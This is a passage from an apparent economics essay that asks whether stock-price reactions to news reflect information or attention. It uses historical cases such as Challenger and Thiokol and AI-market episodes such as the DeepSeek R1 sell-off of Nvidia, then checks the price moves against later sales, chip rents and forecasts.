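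The memo is lost, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the prices from old newspapers. In 1954, Lithium Corp. rose from $5.125 to $28.75, a gain of 461%. Producers of beryllium, thallium and thorium gained 61 to 64%. The United States first tested a lithium-fuelled bomb on 1 March 1954. Lithium Corp.'s shares had risen 73% in the two months before the test and gained another 48% in the three weeks after.

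The method required a company that did little besides produce lithium. DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse also made candidate materials, but Newhard left them out because they were too large and diversified for news about a bomb to move their shares. Similarly, an analyst can learn more about competition between AI developers from Zhipu's shares than from Alphabet's.

The secret was less well kept than the anecdote suggests. On 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal reported that lithium was the key to a new hydrogen bomb, and named three lithium producers. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was also growing quickly, and Lithium Corp.'s profit for the first nine months of 1953 was nearly seven times that of a year earlier. Newhard did not compare the company's shares with those of the other two producers. That comparison would have helped to show whether investors were buying lithium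 producers in general or just this one.

Alchian's own account has problems too. He remembered the price rising to about $13 by December 1953, but it didn't reach $13 until March 1954, after the test. *Explosive returns* (Struby 2024) applied a modern event study to late 1953, when Alchian said he had followed the prices. Lithium Corp.'s cumulative abnormal return was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December. But when Struby ended the estimation period one month earlier, the result was significant only at the 10% level. When he added data from later in 1954 to the estimate of normal returns, the cumulative return was not significant until the end of March.

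Investors may also have paid too much. They picked the right metal, but the share price was a poor forecast of what the company would earn from it. The price rose 5.6-fold in 1954, while the accounts that Newhard reproduces imply that profit per share rose only from 36 cents in 1953 to 87 cents in 1958, its highest point of the decade.

### The faulty part in the Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four listed companies had built or serviced its main parts. The figures in the table come from *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003).

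| Company | Work on the shuttle | Share of sales to NASA | Largest fall in the first half hour | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | −5.1% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | −8.5% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | −6.1% | −2.5% |
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | Trading halted | −11.9% |

So many people tried to sell Thiokol stock that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. When trading resumed, the price was 6% lower, and it kept falling while the other three stocks recovered. More than four months later, a presidential commission concluded that seals in Thiokol's boosters had failed in the cold.

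Thiokol depended on NASA more than the others did, so its stock might have fallen furthest whoever was to blame. Maloney and Mulherin reply that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. When the same objection came up in a blog discussion, Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005), James Surowiecki, who had retold the story in a book, accepted that it might explain part of the gap. But he pointed out that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. An earlier event study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that investors singled out Thiokol, but that it took them days.

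Thiokol's market value fell by about $200 million, and Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the accident eventually cost the company about the same amount. Most of their estimate is the $150 million of profit Thiokol gave up on a later NASA contract that it decided not to bid on, and another $40 million is profit it gave up on repairs. Both figures assume that profit is 10% of sales. At 5%, the total would be about $112 million, so the close match depends on that assumption.

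It is still unclear how the information reached investors. Thiokol's engineers had known about the seals and had advised against launching that morning. But Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by company insiders that day, and everyone who sold before the halt together saved only about $114,000. Engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades, so some of them may have sold.

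The best evidence that the prices reflected information is that they contradicted the press coverage. The next morning's New York Times mentioned fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. Investors had at first sold Martin Marietta heavily too, but its shares had recovered most of their loss by the previous day's close.

The shuttle case is clear because only four companies were plausible suspects, some people already knew about the fault, everyone heard the news at the same moment, and an official inquiry later established the cause. Few AI episodes have these features. Both this case and Alchian's are also famous because the prices turned out to be right, and people are less likely to write about accidents after which the wrong company's shares fell. Even a random pick among the four shuttle contractors had a one-in-four chance of being right.

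### Price moves without news

Studies that look at all price moves, and not just the memorable ones, are less flattering to investors. Shiller (1981), in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much*, gives the argument behind the finding that prices vary more than later dividends justify. Let P be today's price and P* the present value of the dividends that companies go on to pay. If P is the best possible forecast of P*, then:

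P* = P + U

Here U is the forecast error. It can't be correlated with P, because investors could then improve the forecast by adjusting for the correlation. The variances therefore add up:

Var(P*) = Var(P) + Var(U)

Since Var(U) cannot be negative, P should vary no more than P*. In Shiller's data it varies far more.

Share prices fell by more than 80% between 1929 and 1932, much more than the drop in dividends during the Great Depression justified. Dividends on the Standard and Poor's index were 10 to 25% below their long-run trend in only four years (1933, 1934, 1935 and 1938). At Shiller's discount rate, one year's dividends are worth about 5% of the share price, so four years of dividends 25% below trend would justify a fall of about 5%. Anghel and Caraiani (2021), in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, found that prices still moved much more than dividends justified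 between 1963 and 2018, although the excess was a third smaller than in Shiller's period.

This evidence covers the whole market over many years. It gives a reason to doubt the general level of AI share prices, but it can't show whether Nvidia should have fallen 17% on a particular Monday. Nobody can calculate P* for Nvidia yet, because most of the payments are still to come.

In *R²* (1988), Richard Roll tried to explain the returns of individual large American companies with hindsight, using economy-wide influences and the returns of other companies in the same industry. On average, these explained only about 35% of the variation in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns. Company news seemed to account for little of the rest, because the percentages hardly rose when he dropped all the days around press reports about a company.

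Some of the unexplained movement could come from people trading on private information, as Thiokol's engineers might have done. *Inside Information and Public News* allows for private and public information and still finds most price movements unexplained. For the market as a whole, *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989) could attribute no more than about a third of the variation to economic news. It found no major news on many of the days with the largest moves.

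An ordinary fall of 2 or 3% in an AI company's shares therefore doesn't need an identifiable cause, but a fall of 17% probably does. Roll found that the frequency of extreme returns changed considerably when he left out news days, which suggests that news matters more for the largest moves than for typical ones.

### Old news on the front page

Stock prices sometimes respond strongly to information that is already public. On a Sunday in May 1998, the New York Times ran a front-page story about a possible cancer treatment that the biotechnology company EntreMed was developing. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. They opened at $85 on Monday and closed near $52. The journal Nature had published the findings more than five months earlier, and newspapers, including the Times, had reported them then.

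The shares stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, and other biotechnology companies' shares rose too. The front-page placement may have been information in itself, because it showed that experienced science editors took the findings seriously, but it is hard to believe that this more than quadrupled the company's value.

Shiller notes that some observers take excess volatility to mean that "animal spirits" or mass psychology move prices. His later work on narrative economics compares popular stories to epidemics. A story spreads when each person who hears it passes it on to more than one other, and it can change what people buy and sell whether or not it is true. "A Chinese startup did for $6 million what cost the Americans billions" is the kind of story that spreads easily.

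### Why did investors take a week to react to DeepSeek?

Nvidia lost $590 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 and a month after it published V3's training cost. On 24 January, the last trading day before the fall, Nvidia's share price was slightly higher than on the day V3 came out. If prices reflect all public information, news that justified the loss must have come out over the weekend of 25 and 26 January. If no such news came out, investors were either slow to react to what was already public or reacting to the attention it was getting.

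The V3 report alone may not have justified selling. It described a cheap general-purpose model, and only R1 showed that a developer could turn such a model into one that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best. If so, investors took four trading days to react, not a month. The Stargate data-centre project, announced on 21 January, was good news for chip demand and could have hidden an earlier reaction.

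Investors' slow understanding of R1 would explain the four-day delay. To work out R1's effect on Nvidia's profits, an investor had to read a technical report, judge whether other developers could copy the method, and estimate how much more AI people would use at lower prices. But anyone who had worked this out by Tuesday could have earned 17% in a week by selling Nvidia's shares short. The delay suggests that few people had worked it out, or that those people lacked the money or confidence to act on it.

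Another explanation is that investors were waiting for confirmation, which fits Taboga's account of the timing. DeepSeek's cost figures and test scores were self-reported, so a cautious investor would discount both. R1's weights were public, so outsiders could test the model and measure what it cost to run.

But this confirmation was limited, because nobody outside DeepSeek could check what training had cost. The most visible news that weekend was that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, which showed that ordinary people liked it. That was bad for OpenAI, but a popular AI app still needs chips. The ranking was a reason to sell chipmakers' shares only if it convinced investors that cheap models were good enough to replace expensive ones.

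The third explanation is that a story spread. In this account, investors learned little about AI that weekend, but each learned that everyone else was talking about DeepSeek. Even an investor who thinks a story is wrong has a reason to sell on Monday morning if others are about to. The story that spread also left out the qualifications in DeepSeek's report, which is easier to explain if people were repeating what they had heard than if they were reading the report.

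### What people were discussing, and when

If attention caused the fall in prices, attention should have risen first. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) provide some evidence on the timing in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. They collected posts mentioning DeepSeek from 17 groups of users on the social network Bluesky, including AI researchers, economists and marine biologists.

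Discussion rose slightly soon after 20 January in the groups closest to AI, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. Most other groups showed little interest until 27 January. This fits the idea that specialists noticed R1 about a week before everyone else. But the specialists' early interest didn't move prices, so either few of them traded or they didn't see R1 as a threat to Nvidia.

Engagement peaked 1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of 27 January in ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate. Huynh and colleagues count a user as engaged for 24 hours after each post, so the busiest 24 hours began between about 7 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. on 27 January. By then, shares in SoftBank and the chip-equipment maker Advantest had already fallen in Tokyo. On Bluesky, at least, the peak of discussion mostly followed the sell-off and may partly have resulted from it.

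The study also estimates that on 27 January, Bluesky users who followed nobody then discussing DeepSeek were 19 to 505 times as likely to start posting about it as in a quiet period, depending on the group. Many of them had presumably heard about it elsewhere. Word of mouth on Bluesky had a weaker effect. In the model, discussion can grow through the network by itself if a number called R₀ is above 1, and at the peak R₀ ranged from 0.7 to 1.8.

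None of this rules out attention as a cause. Bluesky's users are not a sample of investors, and the download ranking shows that public interest was already high on Sunday. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as the event date partly because share prices fell that day, so their estimates cannot separate the effect of the app from that of the crash.

### Tests that separate information from attention

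Four comparisons can help distinguish price moves driven by information from those driven by attention and stories. If information drives the move, investors should react when a fact first becomes public, not when it later attracts wide attention. They should sell the companies that the fact actually harms. Prices should not return to their earlier level unless new information justifies it. People in a position to know the fact should have traded early. The table applies the first three comparisons to five episodes.

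| Episode | Delay after first publication | Companies that moved most | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Minutes | The one at fault | The fall lasted at least two months |
| EntreMed | More than five months | The developer, then other biotechnology companies | Fell from $52 but stayed above $30 for three weeks |
| DeepSeek R1 | Four trading days, or a month after V3 | Chip and power companies | Nvidia rose 8.9% the next day |
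| TurboQuant | Eleven months after the paper, two days after the blog post | Memory makers, but also processor and hard-disk makers | Samsung and SK Hynix recovered most of their further losses on Friday |
| Kimi K3 | The next trading session | Competing Chinese developers | Zhipu fell another 19.6% on Monday |

Google's TurboQuant is the AI episode most like EntreMed, because investors reacted only when Google publicised an old paper. There was also war news, and unrelated companies fell along with the memory makers, so the episode is almost worthless as evidence of what investors knew about memory demand.

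The reaction to Kimi K3 is the best evidence that price moves reflect information, because investors sold Zhipu at the first opportunity but hardly any Tencent. Taboga describes the reaction as almost immediate, but his event windows follow the timing given in market commentary, so they are not independent evidence of when investors reacted. The reaction could also have been excessive despite being quick, and Zhipu's price seemed inflated beforehand.

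DeepSeek provides mixed evidence. The delay in the market's reaction counts against the information account, but investors did distinguish between companies. Meta and Apple rose that day, even though headlines described a crisis for American AI companies. A simple panic about American technology would have pulled them down too. Investors could still have been reacting to a slightly more detailed story, since anyone who had heard that AI would need fewer chips also knew which shares to sell. Thiokol's fall is stronger evidence for the information account because no public story had yet pointed to the company.

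The test for reversal has little power in a single case. If Nvidia's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, as in earlier examples, their total over 60 trading days has a standard deviation of 19%. Nvidia could therefore have regained the entire 17% within three months by chance, or lost as much again. Even Thiokol's lasting fall is weak evidence by this standard. Its daily returns had a standard deviation of 1.86%, which is about 12% over two months, the same size as the fall.

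The next day's rebound is more informative, because a single day adds less noise. Nvidia's 8.9% rise on 28 January recovered about 44% of the value it had lost, and was more than three times the assumed daily standard deviation. Some investors evidently decided the price had fallen too far. They also had an extra day to read about the Jevons paradox, so the rebound might reflect better understanding as well as fading panic.

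It is almost impossible to tell from daily prices who traded. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek knew about the model before anyone else, and AI researchers understood it within days. If these people had sold Nvidia heavily in January, its price would probably have fallen gradually before the 27th, and it didn't. But informed trading isn't always visible in the data. Maloney and Mulherin had a record of every trade in Thiokol and still couldn't identify the informed traders.

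The evidence suggests that the confirmation of R1's quality was real news and that investors chose sensibly which shares to sell. But they sold mainly because of the low cost of training, which had been public for a month. Attention therefore probably determined when the shares fell, and may have added a good deal to the size of the fall. An analyst can put some trust in which companies fell on 27 January, but much less in the size of the 17% drop.

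Borri and colleagues found that companies whose shares move with AI use gradually outperformed. This may be a milder case of the same slowness.

### Selling that has nothing to do with beliefs

Some investors have to sell when prices fall, which can make a price move larger than any change in beliefs would justify. Suppose a leveraged fund promises investors twice Nvidia's return each day. It has $5 billion of investors' money and borrows another $5 billion, giving it $10 billion of exposure to the shares. If Nvidia falls 17%, the exposure shrinks to $8.3 billion and the investors' money to $3.3 billion. To offer twice the next day's return, the fund needs only $6.6 billion of exposure, so it must sell $1.7 billion before the close.

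In general, a fund with assets A that promises L times the daily return r must trade:

L × (L − 1) × A × r

When r is negative, the fund sells. Funds that bet against a share also sell, because with L = −1 the multiplier is 2, the same as for the fund that promises double the return. Both kinds of fund therefore push the price further in the direction it has already moved.

The effect on Nvidia was probably small. Roughly $100 billion of its shares changed hands on 27 January, so a sale of $1.7 billion would have been less than 2% of the total. The timing doesn't fit either, because these funds do most of their adjusting near the close, and most of Nvidia's fall came before regular trading began, with the stock opening about 12% lower. Thiokol's first 6% fall similarly came while trading was halted.

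Crowded positions, in which many funds hold the same shares with borrowed money, could matter more. Take a hedge fund with $100 million of its own and $200 million of loans, all invested in AI shares. A 10% fall leaves it with $270 million of shares, of which $70 million is its own money. If its lender caps its holdings at three times its own money, it must sell $60 million of shares. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds then have to sell too. They may sell whatever is easiest, including shares the news did not affect.

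Forced selling could explain why Vistra fell further than Nvidia in January 2025. But it should also have hit Meta, which many of the same funds owned, and Meta rose. An analyst would need to know what the funds held and how much they had borrowed to measure how much of Vistra's fall came from forced sales, and most of that information is private.

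## Did later events bear out the price moves?

Most of the reasons investors had for selling are private, but anyone can check whether the things they seemed to fear came true.

### How to score a price

A share price is an average over many possible futures, so one outcome can't prove it wrong. Suppose a chipmaker's share would be worth $100, but investors see a 30% chance that cheap AI models will halve the company's profits. They will pay $85. If the threat passes, the share returns to $100 and selling at $85 looks like a mistake. But if investors judge such risks correctly, the threat should pass seven times out of ten.

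A recovery also reflects everything investors learned in the meantime. With the daily standard deviation of 2.5% assumed earlier, Nvidia's abnormal returns over a year have a standard deviation of about 40% (2.5 × √252). If its entire 17% fall had been a mistake that investors corrected within a year, the shares would have gained an extra 20%, which is only half a standard deviation. An average gain of that size would be statistically significant only after about 15 such episodes.

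A run of errors in one direction is stronger evidence than a single error, especially if the forecasts are independent. Six independent forecasts that are each equally likely to be too high or too low will all be too low only once in 64 times. But forecasts of chip sales, AI revenue and test scores could all be too low because AI improved faster than people expected, in which case six errors might be little more evidence than one.

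### Nvidia after DeepSeek R1

Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a profit of $65.3 billion for that last quarter, more than Nvidia's free cash flow for the whole financial year before the crash.

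Taboga sees the growth in chip sales as an example of the Jevons paradox. But growth alone doesn't contradict the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price, because nobody can observe what sales would have been without R1. If R1 permanently cut spending on Nvidia's chips by 17%, then without R1 the company's revenue in early 2026 would have been $99 billion, a rise of 125% in a year instead of 86%.

We can instead compare Nvidia's sales with the sales its share price required. Suppose again that investors want a return of 10% a year, that after five years the company is worth 20 times its earnings, and that profit is 55% of sales. Nvidia's value of about $3.47 trillion before the crash then required yearly sales of $508 billion by early 2030, and its value of $2.88 trillion afterwards required $422 billion. By October 2026 Nvidia was selling at a rate of $463 billion a year, so it had passed the lower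 figure more than three years early. By this measure, investors were too pessimistic on 27 January 2025.

Nvidia's later share price supports a less consistent answer. *Nvidia-Aktie vor dem Tag der Wahrheit* (2026) reports that the shares reached a record $243.37 in early October 2026, which corresponds to a market value of about $5.9 trillion. 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) reports that they were down to $136.81 during trading on 4 December, when the company was worth $3.30 trillion. It ended that day at about $3.35 trillion. The table compares these values with what Nvidia had to be worth for investors to have earned 10% a year, ignoring dividends and share buybacks, which would add a few per cent to their return.

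| Date of judgement | Needed by those who held from before the crash | Needed by those who bought after it | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2026 | $4.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $5.9 trillion |
| 4 December 2026 | $4.1 trillion | $3.4 trillion | $3.35 trillion |

By October, anyone who had bought on the day of the crash had doubled their money, so the crash looked like a mistake. Two months later, the same buyer had earned roughly the return investors normally require, which suggests the price after the crash was about right. But the later price is also a forecast, and it reflected Jensen Huang's resignation and the reported accounting investigation as well.

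Sales and share prices support different answers because investors in December 2026 doubted that Nvidia's profits would last. They valued the company at only about 13 times its latest quarterly profit, annualized. The January 2025 fall must also have mostly reflected expectations about distant profits, most of which are still to come. Investors who expected R1 to reduce chip sales within two years were wrong, but those who worried about profits in the 2030s may still be right.

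### AI use and chip rents

Estimates of AI use point the same way as Nvidia's sales. Taboga gives weekly figures for OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Share of those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use of OpenRouter grew 109-fold in 18 months. But OpenRouter handles a small and unrepresentative part of AI use, and some of its growth must come from customers who previously bought directly from developers. The traffic figures are also hard to reconcile. Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's traffic in May 2026 at about 100 trillion tokens a month, while Taboga's July figure comes to about 250 trillion. Either traffic more than doubled in two months or the two sources count differently.

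Tokens are also a poor measure of compute. By April 2026, much of OpenRouter's traffic was text that the model had already processed and could read from a cache, which takes much less computation. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it roughly quadrupled in the 18 months in which OpenRouter's traffic grew 109-fold. The estimate shows no lasting slowdown after R1, but a pause of a few months would hardly change it.

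Chip rents help show whether demand kept up with this supply. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. Yet on 7 September 2026 the H100, a processor Nvidia had launched four years earlier, rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, according to data from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Companies that couldn't get enough new chips were renting old ones.

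That shortage seems to have eased by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, cut the rent it charges for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to 35%, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The same article said Anthropic would reportedly not renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips.

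SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. The research firm attributed this to new supply rather than weak demand, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, long contracts had tied up nearly all new chips, so few could be rented for less than three years and the prices of short leases meant little. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents for large, well-connected clusters were still rising and that only clusters with fewer than about 5,000 chips had become cheaper. Musk has an interest in saying so, but SpaceX was also trying to rent chips from others at the time.

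Rental data are too inconsistent to support a precise conclusion. In mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sources also disagree about whether rents rose in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that they did.

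### Memory after TurboQuant

Investors who sold shares in memory makers in March 2026 because of Google's compression method presumably expected weaker demand for memory. By December there was a shortage. Android Authority, citing the market researcher IDC, reported on 3 December that supply agreements and AI orders had taken about half of available memory capacity. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%.

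This is evidence that anyone who feared a glut within the year was wrong. In the earlier example, TurboQuant reduced the memory each task needed by a third, which a 50% rise in use would offset. OpenRouter's traffic grew almost eightfold between January and July. But investors had presumably expected much of that growth, and a shortage depends on the number of factories as well as on demand. TurboQuant might have made the shortage slightly milder, which would justify a small fall in memory shares. Because of the Iran news that day, we can't tell how much of the actual fall was a reaction to TurboQuant.

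### Kimi K3 and its competitors

When Zhipu lost a third of its value in July, investors seemed to expect that a second strong open-weight developer would stop it from raising prices. Its shares and MiniMax's fell again in August, October and November, which suggests that investors had not simply panicked in July. But the later falls came from many of the same investors, so they are not independent evidence that Zhipu was losing business.

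The prices customers pay for models are better evidence. EconoTimes reported that paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026, but the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%. Spending had grown 40% the month before. The average price also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no developer cuts its prices. Either way, it had become harder to charge more. Many other models came out between July and November, so not all of this can be attributed to K3.

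The fall in American developers' share of OpenRouter's traffic is weak evidence of K3's effect. Their share was already 23% in the week beginning 20 July, four days after the release, so nearly all of the fall from 62% in January must have happened before K3 came out. Traffic to their closed models still nearly tripled over those six months, so other developers gained share by winning most of the new use rather than by taking existing use.

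Taboga notes that Anthropic soon released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Moonshot lacked capacity and so paused new subscriptions, but this protected competitors less than it might have, because other companies could run K3 themselves once its weights were public.

Investors were right not to treat K3 as a threat to chip demand. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that included K3's release and $115.8 billion for the next. OpenAI fell more than Anthropic in the futures market, and by December it was missing its revenue target. In such a thin market, one correct ranking of two companies could easily be luck.

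### Nvidia without China

Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer. This fits the fall of April 2025, when investors reacted as if the company had lost its Chinese H20 business for good. It does not fit well with the July 2025 rise, when investors added about $160 billion to Nvidia's value on news that those sales would resume. The weak reaction in December 2025, when President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, now looks well judged.

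Whether each of these three reactions proved right depended on what the same two governments did next, so they aren't three independent tests. The forecast is also an assumption about one quarter rather than a count of chips, and restricted chips still reach Chinese users by other routes.

Investors may have been right that Nvidia would permanently lose its Chinese customers but overestimated how much profit it would lose as a result. In April 2025 analysts put the lost sales at $10 to $16 billion a year. By late 2026 Nvidia expected to sell that much every 8 to 12 days, even without sales to China. If chips were scarce enough for customers to bid up rents for four-year-old ones, Nvidia could probably have sold much of the same factory output elsewhere and made up much of the lost profit.

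It is too early to judge whether the market reacted correctly to the remote-access rule of November 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rule has left about 300 megawatts of capacity in need of new tenants. That is a small amount compared with the other supply it lists, which includes more than 600 megawatts from a programme in which Nvidia works with smaller cloud companies and 3 gigawatts that SpaceX is building.

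### Why software sales are a weak test

Strong sales at Salesforce or Thomson Reuters in 2026 wouldn't show that investors had been wrong to sell software shares at the start of the year. Business customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so revenue responds slowly. In the earlier example, a 36% chance that AI would wipe out a company's profits in ten years' time was enough to explain a 25% fall in its share price. The company's sales in 2026 would be the same whether or not that danger was real.

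Current sales are more useful for testing the belief that AI would replace these products immediately. If 20 companies each faced a separate 25% chance of immediate ruin, the chance that all would survive would be 0.3%. But if they all depended on the same question, such as whether AI agents can replace business software at all, that chance would be 75%, and their survival would prove little. Contract renewals and the prices new customers pay should show damage sooner than total revenue does.

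### Did other forecasters do better?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what these leaders predicted for the next six months would take between six and 18 months would have done well.

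The table sets some of these forecasts beside those of stock analysts.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, year to January 2026 | Stock analysts, 2024 | $138 billion | About $216 billion |
| Nvidia's sales, year to January 2027 | Stock analysts, earlier in 2026 | $391 billion | About $424 billion, if Nvidia meets its own forecast |
| Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026 | Stock analysts, before February 2026 | $147 billion | Amazon planned $200 billion |
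| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |

All six forecasts were too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Investment also kept exceeding plans. By October, Amazon intended to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and Fortune's figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta add up to as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

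The errors are not independent, because faster progress in AI would raise all of these numbers. AI also accelerated during the period Todd examined, which makes anyone who habitually predicts more progress look more accurate. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, which Todd considers correct, and his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier developers by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

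Borri and colleagues found that companies whose shares move with AI use kept outperforming, which suggests that investors, too, repeatedly expected too little. Public attention doesn't seem to account for the weekly gap, which was 69.1 basis points when the estimates controlled for how often people searched for AI on Google, compared with 60.4 without that control.

Nvidia's share price provides less clear evidence. If investors in January 2025 had underestimated AI as badly as the analysts did, holding the shares should have been very profitable. The company's value rose 69% from just before the crash to its record in October 2026, but by 4 December it was about 3% lower than before the crash, even though Nvidia had sold far more chips than analysts once thought likely. Either investors had anticipated more of the growth than analysts had, or they had since lost confidence in what would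 follow it.

Stock prices and forecasters' predictions also measure different things. Nobody can infer a FrontierMath score from Nvidia's share price, and superforecasters' predictions don't change every few seconds, as stock prices do. A fair comparison would need forecasts of the same quantity, such as Nvidia's sales in a given year, from both sources on the same day.

### Testing whether price reactions improve forecasts

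A researcher could test directly whether reactions to AI news contain useful forecasts. Take analysts' predictions of a company's sales just before a piece of news, and calculate how far each one later proved wrong. Then estimate:

forecast error = a + b × abnormal return + u

The forecast error is actual sales minus predicted sales, and u is the part the reaction doesn't explain. If b is positive, companies whose shares rose on the news later sold more than analysts had predicted. To show that the reaction was useful in practice, the researcher would estimate a and b from earlier events and check whether they improved forecasts for later ones. Analysts also revise their predictions after the news, so a harder test is whether the reaction still improves on the revised predictions.

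No study has shown that stock market reactions to AI events improve forecasts of chip sales, capital expenditure or AI capability. The closest result is that companies whose shares moved with the use of AI agents later mentioned agents more often in their filings and increased their job postings more slowly. However, that result is based on months of ordinary price movements rather than reactions to particular news.

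Five episodes are far too few to estimate b. The 65 model releases that Borri and colleagues examined, combined with later sales at thousands of companies, would offer a better chance of estimating it, although companies' reactions to the same release are not independent. The test would also need releases from a period when AI progress disappointed investors. Otherwise, a method that raised every forecast would look as good as one that used information in prices.
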